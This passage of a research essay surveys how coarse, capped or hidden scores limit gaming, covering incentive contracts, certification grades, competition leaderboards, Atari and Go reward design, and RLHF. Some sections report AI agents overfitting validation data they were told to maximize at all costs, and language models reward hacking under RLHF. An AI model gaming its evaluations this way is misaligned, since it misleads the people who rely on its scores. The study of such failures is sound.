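An evaluator who needs strong incentives on several tasks could instead keep the agent uncertain about which will count most. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study this in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. In their model, an agent has two tasks and privately knows which one is easier, while the evaluator wants a reasonable amount of work on both. They prove that if pay is linear and the weights are public, the evaluator can't get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts.

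Their alternative is to commit to a coin toss between two pay schedules and keep the result from the agent until the work is done. Suppose one task will pay $3 a unit and the other $1, and the coin decides which. An agent who puts ten units into one task gets either $30 or $10, while one who does five units of each gets $20 for certain. Both average $20, so an agent who dislikes risk has a reason to balance the work.

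Hiding the weights exposes an agent who still leans towards the easier task to some risk, and the agent will want higher pay in return. For any scheme of this kind, some public contract gets the same total effort with less risk, so hiding the weights is worthwhile only if the better balance between tasks is worth more than the extra pay. Ederer and colleagues show that it never is when the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, when the agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or when the evaluator has little need for balance. Hiding the weights is worthwhile when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent is very risk-averse and the evaluator measures performance with little error.

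American law schools show what can happen when the weights are public. The magazine U.S. News ranked them with a published formula that gave 40% to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to job placement and 15% to resources. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010, U.S. News said it would be less open about its methods.

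Secrecy could also make the scores less accurate. Ball notes that agents may form different beliefs about a hidden formula and so distort their features by different amounts. This kind of variation makes gaming harmful in Frankel and Kartik's model. Hidden weights help most when everyone is equally unsure of them, which is unlikely if some schools can afford consultants to work out the formula.

### Coarse grades where nobody cheats

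Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue that coarse grades draw middling firms into voluntary certification. Their argument holds even when the certifier measures quality perfectly and nobody can fake anything. It depends on what the public assumes about products that firms don't submit for certification.

In the earlier example, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an application cost of 0.4, exact grades attracted only products above 0.8. The public values products below the cutoff at their average quality, which is half the cutoff. A product at the cutoff therefore gains half the cutoff by applying, and at 0.8 this gain just covers the cost. With a pass mark at 0.5, the public values products that pass at 0.75 and the rest at 0.25, so each product in the upper half gains 0.5 by passing, which is more than the cost.

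Exact grades are better than a pass mark when the application cost c is low. With a pass mark, the public's mean squared error is 1/48 for any c up to 0.5. With exact grades it is 2c³/3, which is lower when c is below about 0.31. Most products apply anyway when c is low, so blurring the grades only loses information.

A mixed scheme does better than either. The certifier can give a plain pass to products between 0.4 and 0.8 and publish exact grades above that. The public values a plain pass at 0.6 and an uncertified product at 0.2, and the difference just covers the cost of applying. The error is about 0.011, half of what the simple pass mark gives. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when applying is costly, exact grades for everyone are never the most informative scheme. Their reasoning resembles the lender's small step down from 0.68. Adding a narrow band of plain passes just below the old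 cutoff gains information by taking some products out of the uncertified group, and the information lost by not distinguishing products within the band is negligible.

The certifier also has to commit to withholding exact scores. Once middling firms have applied, it could inform the public better by publishing their scores, but firms that expected this would not apply.

### How far these results reach

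Frankel and Kartik's main results, like Ball's, compare only linear rules, in which each one-point increase in the data changes the decision by the same amount. These results support giving data less weight, but they don't show that an evaluator should round it, cap it or reduce it to pass or fail. In slides on the model, Frankel and Kartik say that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but they defend linear rules as simple and easier to verify and commit to.

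A small model in an appendix comes closest to describing a pass mark. Suppose half of all agents are good and pass a test without effort, while the others can fake a pass at a cost of 0.3. The evaluator wants to give good agents 1 and bad agents 0. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, everyone passes. An evaluator who realizes this will give everyone who passes 0.5. Faking is still worthwhile at that score, so the loss is 0.25, the same as with no test. If the evaluator instead commits to giving 0.65 for a pass and 0.35 for a fail, faking brings no gain. The test then identifies the good agents perfectly, though the evaluator must still give them 0.65 instead of 1, and the loss falls to about 0.12.

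All the bad agents in this version are equally good at faking. In the main model, equal gaming ability makes gaming harmless because it raises every score by the same amount, which the lender can subtract. But when everyone passes a pass-or-fail test, subtracting a constant can't separate good agents from bad ones. A score with a ceiling can therefore lose information even if all agents are equally good at gaming. The remedy is still to make the result matter less, since the test was already pass or fail.

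Another of Ball's results favours coarse decisions more directly. The evaluator accepts only two exact scores, set far apart, and heavily penalizes any other score. Every agent has to distort their score to reach one of the two, and which is easier to reach depends almost entirely on their natural score, so the evaluator can divide agents roughly into above and below average. If gaming ability varies enough, this rule beats the best linear one. Ball considers it unrealistic because agents would need perfect control over their scores, the evaluator would have to measure them without error, and nobody could opt out.

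Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, analyse a much wider range of rules, including ones that approve an agent with a probability that depends on the submitted score. They find that the best rule may even ask agents to submit falsified scores, because the cost of falsifying can help the evaluator tell agents apart. The best rule overall may therefore not be the one that minimizes gaming.

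The case for down-weighting also weakens if the evaluator partly values gaming ability. A college might value a talent for studying to the test, since it could help with later courses. In Frankel and Kartik's model with m = 1 and independent traits, the best weight rises above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the evaluator wants to match.

Sometimes the effort that raises a score also improves the real outcome. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, give the example of car insurers who charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. If the course only attracts people who were already careful, the discount will draw in careless drivers, and taking the course will become a worse guide to risk. If the course teaches people to drive more safely, the discount stays accurate and the insurer also pays for fewer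 accidents. In that case, giving the course less weight to discourage gaming would discourage safer driving.

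## A competition leaderboard that hides small improvements

Entrants in a machine-learning competition can inflate their scores by accident, unlike the borrowers in Frankel and Kartik's model, who do it on purpose. The organizer gives entrants labelled examples for training and a test set of other examples whose labels stay hidden. Entrants submit predicted labels for the test set, see their score on a public leaderboard, change their model and try again, sometimes hundreds of times.

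The test set is only a sample, so every score contains some luck. On 4,000 items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. Suppose a team submits 100 unrelated models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and keeps the one that scores highest. That model will score about 52%, which is 2 points too high, even though the team has done nothing dishonest.

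In adaptive overfitting, entrants use earlier scores to choose new models, and the models come to fit accidents of the test set. An entrant who does this deliberately can overfit much more. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated an entrant who combined random guesses according to the scores they received. With 1,000 test items, about 1,000 submissions raised the displayed accuracy from 50% to 80%, although the entrant knew nothing about the problem.

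Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, divides each test set into a public part, whose scores appear during the competition, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. This protects the choice of winner, but teams can still inflate their scores on the public leaderboard. In a contest about detecting Higgs bosons, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had been adjusting its model semi-automatically to raise its public score.

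### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that withholds most scores. The organizer chooses a step size, and the leaderboard then treats each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the score on the public test items.
2. If the score beats the entrant's displayed best by more than the step, it displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
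3. Otherwise it displays the old best again.

With a step of 1 point, six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 4 | 69.0% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.6% | 73% |

The entrant can't tell that the fifth submission was better than the third, or that the fourth was much worse.

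Blum and Hardt define a leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any time, between the displayed best score and the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. They bound this error by counting what an entrant can learn. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so with a 1-point step the display can change only about 100 times, however many models the entrant submits. The entrant learns only when the display changed and to what. There are far fewer such histories than sequences of exact scores, so the feedback can lead the entrant to far fewer different models, and the test set has to estimate accuracy well only for those.

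With n test items and k submissions, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under full disclosure, where the leaderboard shows every score, a determined entrant can push the error to the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 test items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the full-disclosure figure by 10 and the Ladder's by about 1.13.

But the guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the formula allows an error of more than 20 points even at the best step size. Zheng estimates that a precision of 0.1 takes about a thousand test items and a precision of 0.01 about a million. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the bound by adding randomness, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of 8.

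In practice, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. When Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a 4,000-item leaderboard, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce in the best of the same number of random submissions. Under Kaggle's system, the displayed score soon stopped reflecting true performance.

A step that suits the start of a competition may be too large by the end, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own step size. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each item and uses a step of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. With 4,000 items, the step is about 0.35 points if one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of them, and about 1.1 points if they differ on half. This suits competitions because a team's successive models tend to make the same mistakes, and a small gain between similar models is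 less likely to be luck than the same gain between dissimilar ones.

The step is only about one standard error, so a model that is no better than the last one still has roughly a 15% chance of passing. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, since it does not correct for being repeated many times. Zheng found that entrants could exploit this version by making tiny changes, which shrink the step. Extra accounts weaken every version, because an entrant who used a new account for each submission would see every score, as under full disclosure.

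### What honest entrants lose

Blum and Hardt tried the self-setting version on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items and the private one 8,400. The self-setting version swapped sixth and eighth place in the private top ten and reordered fifth, sixth and seventh in the public top ten. These changes are within the noise. On the private data, only two of the nine submissions behind the public leader differed significantly from it.

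The Ladder therefore did almost no damage to the rankings in that contest. But there was little overfitting for it to prevent, and the entrants had seen their exact scores while they were building their models. Rescoring old submissions can't show how much worse the models would have been with less feedback.

Suppose a team finds three changes, each worth a real 0.4 points, and the leaderboard's step is 1 point. If the leaderboard starts out showing the team's exact score, the first change won't move the displayed score, and neither will adding the second. If the team drops every change that doesn't move the displayed score, it will never reach the combined gain of 1.2 points. It could test small changes on some of its own labelled data instead, but in a contest with little data it can't spare much.

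Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related restriction on AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude, that build machine-learning models. The agents worked on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Some saw an exact score for each submission, while others learned only whether it had beaten their best so far. On data that neither group had seen, the agents given less feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on all eight tasks.

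This suggests that the agents didn't need to know how large each gain was. It doesn't establish how much the Ladder would hinder them, because this version had no minimum step, so the agents still learned of every improvement, however small.

### Small data sets and LadderBoot

In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues found that the Ladder reveals too much in small contests where entrants predict a quantity instead of a label. They were concerned with biomedical challenges, which may use data from a clinical trial that is hard to repeat.

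Whenever the display changes, the entrant learns that the latest addition to the model fits the public data. An entrant who keeps that addition and searches for the next can build a model that fits the public data only by coincidence. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 120 cases with 1,000 features, none of them related to the outcome, and put about a third of the cases on the public leaderboard. Ten rounds of searching cut the public error to about 0.4, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average. The expected error on the final test data was still close to 1.

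Their remedy, LadderBoot, adds noise to the displayed score. It draws items at random from the public test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the set, then calculates the score on that sample. It does this b times and displays the average. With b at 1,000 or even 100, the average was steady enough for an entrant to see which submissions had brought an improvement, but with b at 10 this became hard to see. On brain-scan data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, LadderBoot allowed less overfitting than the Ladder at every setting they tried.

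Even with noisy scores, the organizer still has to limit submissions or reject duplicates, because an entrant can submit the same model many times and average the scores. Submission limits also deprive honest entrants of feedback, but vaguer scores allow the organizer to relax those limits. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that an organizer who now allows 3 submissions might safely allow perhaps 30 with the Ladder, or 300 with LadderBoot.

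### How much overfitting there was to prevent

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had overfitted the public items, their public scores should have been better than their private ones.

In the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, public and private scores mostly matched. Among the top tenth of submissions to the four busiest competitions, they differed by about 1 point at most. Five competitions had larger average gaps, but one had a faulty split between public and private items, and the other four had very little test data. One public test set contained only 90 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum and question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable.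 *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores move together, with some exceptions.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for nearly ten years. They repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could, then ran old and new models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

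Adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy. The later models should then have lost the most, because they came out of more years of tuning on the same images. But the models kept almost the same order, and the better ones lost slightly less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% on the original ImageNet images to 44.0% on the new ones, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder.

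Blum and Hardt had suggested that overfitting might be rare partly because researchers who act only on clear improvements over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

The Kaggle results are weaker evidence against withholding feedback than they look. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and withholds the scores that decide the prize, so its entrants had little to gain from an inflated public score. The ImageNet results don't have this problem, since researchers commonly tuned their models on the same images they reported results for. The two studies suggest that an organizer with 10,000 test items and a private final test would gain little from the Ladder. The Ladder looks much more worthwhile for an organizer with only a few hundred items that nobody can replace.

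Overfitting depends on incentives as well as the size of the test set. Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting when their agents received exact scores under neutral instructions. They then gave agents direct access to the validation examples used for scoring and told them to maximize the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the agents scored more than 10% better on these examples than on unseen data. The Ladder would not have helped here, because the agents could read the examples and train on them.

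### Leaderboards for language models

Companies that develop language models have commercial reasons to want a high rank, and evaluators have responded by keeping more of their tests private. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses evaluators, such as Scale AI, that hide some or all of how they test models. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, compares the agents' results with the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. Hidden questions are harder to train on, but a developer who gets a score after every attempt can still adapt its model to them.

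Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, rates models from visitors' votes, without a fixed test set. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. The Ladder hides scores from the entrant, whereas Arena let developers see all their scores and choose which one to make public.

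To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. With margins that wide, the higher score of two identical copies would be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points.

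Arena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues gave larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It also pointed out that private testing helps developers find versions that really are better.

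Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026), still lets developers test multiple versions and receive the results privately. If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove the luck from the score without hiding anything from the developer, which a fixed benchmark can't do. However, they don't correct for a developer tuning its model to the tastes of Arena's voters.

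Researchers are still developing ways to limit the feedback from fixed benchmarks or to separate it from the final score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling self-improving AI agents only whether each change was accepted. The test for accepting a change accounts for every sequence of decisions the agent could have seen. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly splits the test items in two, using one part to choose the best version of a system and the other to estimate how good that version is.

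The Ladder's protection also weakens when a leaderboard reports several scores. A model that is mediocre overall may still be the best for someone who cares mainly about coding, so many more submissions count as improvements and receive feedback. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks and counted how often the attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back for checking.

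This happened in 49% of trials on average when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, and in 95% when it revealed the scores on each task for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Some of these attacks used more than 32,000 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

They also tried requiring a minimum improvement of half a point, as the Ladder does. On one benchmark, this cut false winners from 56% to 8% when the leaderboard showed only overall scores, but from 93% to just 67% when it showed scores for each task. Larger minimums reduced false winners further, but they could also hide real improvements and make the displayed scores less accurate.

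## Game-playing programs trained on clipped scores or on wins alone

Games are a good place to measure how much a coarser reward hurts performance, because the true objective is known. Atari games are scored in points and Go games have a winner, so researchers can train a program on a coarser reward and then check how well it plays by the full rules. Designers of game-playing programs have discarded information mainly by capping the reward for each event and by ignoring the margin of victory. They capped rewards mostly to keep learning stable and ignored margins because winning was the goal, and they rarely did either to stop programs from exploiting the reward.

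### Clipped rewards in Atari games

DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games with the same settings for each. Its network predicts how much reward will follow from each possible action. After each action, the training algorithm compares the prediction for that action with the reward received plus the network's prediction for the next moment, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference.

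Larger rewards produce larger prediction errors, and so larger adjustments during training. In Pong every reward is +1 or −1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600 points, so settings that suit one game can make learning fail in the other. DQN's developers therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and +1. Most Atari rewards are larger than that, so nearly every gain counts as exactly 1. Eating a ghost then counts no more than eating a pellet, which *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) values at 25 points.

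Suppose a program can either eat ten pellets in the next few seconds, for 250 points, or eat one ghost and four pellets, for 1,700. Clipping reduces each score to 1, so the rewards are 10 and 5, and training favours the ten pellets. The program learns to score as often as possible instead of earning the most points. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Bowling, where knocking down one pin earns the same clipped reward as knocking down all ten.

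Clipping also hides the size of large losses. The score counter in Asterix has six digits and resets at a million, which gives a program a single reward of −1,000,000 that clipping changes to −1.

Clipping caps the score from each event but not the total, so a program can always increase its total by scoring again. A cap on the total, like the cap at ten in the first section's example, would prevent further increases once the program reached it.

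### Pop-Art and the comparison on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed a method, Pop-Art, that handles large rewards without clipping them. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the totals the network is learning to predict. It subtracts the mean from each total, divides by the standard deviation, and trains the network on the result. Whenever these statistics change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that the network's predictions in points stay the same. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation rises from 10 to 100, the output for a prediction of 50 points changes from 5 to 0.5. The rescaling keeps rewards in proportion, so a ghost worth 1,600 points still counts 64 times as much as a pellet.

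They tested this on 57 games with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of the adjustments varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single setting could suit them all. Clipping cut this to a factor of almost 10,000, and Pop-Art to less than 100. After training, each program played every game 100 times, for up to 30 minutes at a time. These are some of the average scores:

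| Game | Human tester | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 games and worse on 25. On normalized scores, the median difference in its favour was 0.4% and the mean difference was 34%. Overall performance was similar because large gains in some games offset large losses in others. The Pop-Art program learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, but it did slightly worse than random play in Star Gunner.

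In Time Pilot, training on more accurate rewards led to a lower score. The Pop-Art program learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which brings many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped program ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer approach scored more over a whole game. Both programs discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 12 seconds away counted for only about a sixth of its value. Although the full score was the right objective, this discounting led the Pop-Art program to favor the mothership's large immediate reward over a higher total, and clipping offset the problem by shrinking that reward.

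### Why clipping suits many Atari games

Clipping did better in later experiments. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a different kind of program on the 57 games, with eight runs per game. Clipping significantly outperformed Pop-Art overall, although in some games, such as Centipede, the clipped program got stuck with a poor strategy. They concluded that clipping does more than keep the adjustments manageable, because trying to score often is a very good rule of thumb in many Atari games.

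Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) came to the same view in *Return-based Scaling*. Of the methods they compared on single-objective programs, clipping gave the best average score. Contrary to the earlier result, it sometimes scored higher than full rewards even in Ms. Pac-Man. However, they ran each game only once. A program that scores often presumably has to stay alive and keep progressing, which also leads to high totals.

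They also list Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping makes impossible to solve, but keeping the full rewards isn't enough to solve them. In the 2016 comparison, Pop-Art scored higher than clipping in Bowling but well below the human tester, and in Skiing it did worse than clipping.

Hessel and colleagues also tested their programs on 28 simulated control tasks. The version with Pop-Art and other self-adjusting parts did much better than the version with clipping and other Atari conventions. Clipping leaves rewards between 0 and 1 unchanged, and every reward in those tasks lies in that range, so the difference must have come from something else, such as the fixed discount or repeating each action four times. The result therefore isn't evidence against discarding reward magnitude.

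The best results in Schaul and colleagues' experiments came from using both clipped and full rewards. One network learned ten sets of predictions, five from clipped rewards and five from full rewards, each with a different discount. Before each game, the program picked the set most likely to produce a high full score, so it could use predictions learned from clipped rewards when they led to better play by that measure. With the ten sets properly balanced, it clearly beat every program that learned only one set.

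### Compressing the predictions instead

Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the network's predictions of total reward. Their function is roughly a square root:

h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1 + 0.01z for positive z, with the mirror image for negative z.

Compression turns a total of 25 points into 4.35 and 1,600 points into 55, so the larger total is about 13 times the smaller instead of 64 times. To learn from a reward, the algorithm converts its prediction for the next moment back into points, adds the reward and compresses the result.

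Compression never reverses the order of two totals, and Pohlen and colleagues proved that it doesn't change the best way to play a game that involves no chance, though it can when chance is involved. A coin flip between 0 and 100 points is worth 50 on average, but its compressed values average 5.0, while a certain 40 points compresses to 5.8, so the program would take the 40. Compression therefore lets a program tell large rewards from small ones but can make it cautious about gambles.

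Their program, which also learned from human demonstrations, beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. It averaged over 210 in Bowling, compared with 161 for the human. The program did significantly worse in the games they tried when they replaced compression with Pop-Art. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021), compression then became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari, including in Agent57, the leading program at the time.

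Dann and Thangarajah also found cases where these methods fail. They built a game that starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. Pop-Art hardly got past the Pong stage, probably because it began dividing everything by a large number as soon as the Atlantis rewards appeared, which made the Pong rewards too small to learn from. Compression made some progress. In a version of Pong where the reward doubled with every point scored, both methods essentially failed.

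Clipping is less prone to this problem because it prevents large rewards from overwhelming small ones. Dann and Thangarajah got a similar benefit without discarding anything. They split each reward into parts covering the first point, the next 2 points, then 4, then 8, and scaled each part to at most 1. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, and the network learns to predict each part separately. Their program made considerable progress in both artificial games. On six ordinary Atari games, it comfortably beat both Pop-Art and compression in three and lost to one of them in one.

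### AlphaGo's reward for winning

In Go, two players place stones on a board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The second player gets bonus points, called komi, to make up for moving second. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. Silver (2016) describes this second stage as moving the program towards "the correct goal of winning games". The reward depended only on who won, as the college football ratings did after 2002. To choose a move, AlphaGo explored possible continuations and estimated its chance of winning after each.

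Suppose one move wins 99% of the time by about a point, and another wins 97% of the time by about 15. AlphaGo should take the first, giving up points for a better chance of winning. But it also gave up points when doing so didn't make a win more likely. If two moves both win almost every time, their estimated chances of winning are practically equal, so the program doesn't favor the one that keeps more points. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato et al., 2019) traces AlphaGo's weak endgame moves to its win-or-lose reward.

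*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains that rewarding the raw margin would have caused a worse problem. For example, a safe move might win by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise lose by half a point, while a risky move wins by 40 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. The average margin is 0.4 for the safe move and 5 for the risky one, so a program trained on margins would choose the risky move and lose most of its games. Rewarding only wins removes the incentive to take that risk.

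Training on wins alone causes problems when a program is far ahead or far behind. In a handicap game, where the weaker player starts with extra stones, the stronger program may estimate almost no chance of winning whatever it plays. Its estimates then don't distinguish a move that narrows the gap from one that widens it. The 2018 paper lists poor handicap play and needlessly narrow wins among the faults of such programs. The programs had also learned with a fixed komi of 7.5, so they couldn't be used with 6.5, which is common in professional games.

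### Recovering the margin from wins and losses

SAI, the program behind both papers, still learns only from wins and losses, but in games with different amounts of komi, the bonus points given to White. Varying the komi reveals the margin, which results at a single komi would hide. For example, if Black usually wins from a position when komi is 5 points and usually loses when it is 9, Black's lead on the board is about 7 points.

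SAI's network estimates how the chance of winning would change with any number of bonus points x:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(lead + x))),

where β measures how settled the game is. Take a program that leads by 10 points, with β = 1, and a careless move that gives away 2 of them. The move lowers the chance of winning from 99.995% to 99.97%, which is easy to miss. If the program imagines that it has given its opponent 10 extra points, the same move lowers the chance from 50% to 12%. The program can shift its estimates part of the way or all the way towards an even game, and shifting all the way makes it fight for every point.

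Morandin and colleagues tested SAI on a small 9×9 board, where it made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaGo's approach. SAI also beat a professional-level player after giving up 6 additional points.

### KataGo's saturating score term

KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, adds a limited reward for the margin to the reward for winning. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes it, a win counts +1, a loss counts −1, and the final margin x adds

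c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here b is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of its search for a move. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. The reward saturates as the margin grows. On a full-sized board with c at 0.4, finishing 10 points better than predicted adds 0.12 and finishing 40 points better adds 0.29. No margin can add more than 0.4, while winning instead of losing adds 2.

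That is enough to rule out the gamble in the earlier example. If KataGo expected an even game, the steady move would be worth about 0.8 and the gamble about −0.4. KataGo may still accept a small risk for extra points. Scoring five points more than expected adds 0.066, as much as raising the chance of winning by 3.3 percentage points.

The curve is steepest at x₀, so small improvements in the score always matter, even in a lopsided game. When a program predicts that it will lose by 60 points, recovering 5 points adds about ten times as much as it would if the curve were centred on zero.

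Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, reports that KataGo became popular for finding strong moves from great disadvantages, which other programs trained in AlphaZero's style do badly. Lantz's *go lives* describes a 2026 exhibition match in which the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo started with a two-stone handicap, lost the first game to KataGo and won the next two.

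How much of this strength comes from the score term is unclear, because KataGo also practised on handicap games and unusual komi, and Wu's tests of individual features didn't include a version without the term. The tests did show that the score helps KataGo learn when it is used as a prediction target. The network is trained to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, and without these two predictions it needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. A wrong ownership prediction shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which a loss alone doesn't. Because these predictions add nothing to the reward, a designer can use the margin to teach a program without rewarding it for winning by more.

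### When the discarded size mattered

A win at Go counts the same whatever the margin, so a program that only has to beat its opponent loses nothing by winning narrowly. Ignoring the margin makes the program less useful to people who want something else from it, such as advice on the best endgame or a good handicap game. Trying to improve the margin can also help a losing program win, because narrowing the gap gives a weaker opponent more chances to make a mistake that loses the game.

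In Atari, the size of each reward is part of the objective, but ignoring it does little harm in many games. Size matters most when the best play means passing up frequent small rewards for a rare large one, or avoiding a rare large loss. An average over 57 games is a poor guide to whether a new task has this structure. Checking whether clipped and full rewards rank a sample of episodes differently would be more informative.

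The comparisons also don't measure the main possible benefit of a cap, because the programs mostly earned their points by playing well. A cap that loses a little accuracy may be much more useful where a very high score is more likely to mean that something has gone wrong, as it can with language models.

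## Capped rewards in training language models on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model has learned mostly from comparisons of ordinary answers, so a very high score may mean that an answer is excellent, or that it has some odd feature the reward model scores too highly. Training makes such answers more common in either case.

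In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a small model that, when asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, strung together phrases like "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". When another user asked it to compare the price of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches and snorkelling but gave no comparison. They also checked the reward model's predictions against the verdicts of a stronger language model. Answers with a higher predicted chance of being preferred did win more often, but predictions above about 80% were less reliable.

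*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose scores partly reflect a feature unrelated to quality.

| Answer | Probability under the base policy | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The base policy's answers have an average acceptability of 0.74. Training with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.05 raises this to 0.86, mainly by replacing B with A. If β is only 0.005, the model gives answer C 69% of the time and the average falls to 0.55. Capping scores at 0.6 prevents this by making A and C tie. A then remains far more common than C, as it was under the base policy, and the average reaches 0.88. But a cap at 0.45 would make all three answers tie, so training would not change the model.

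### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

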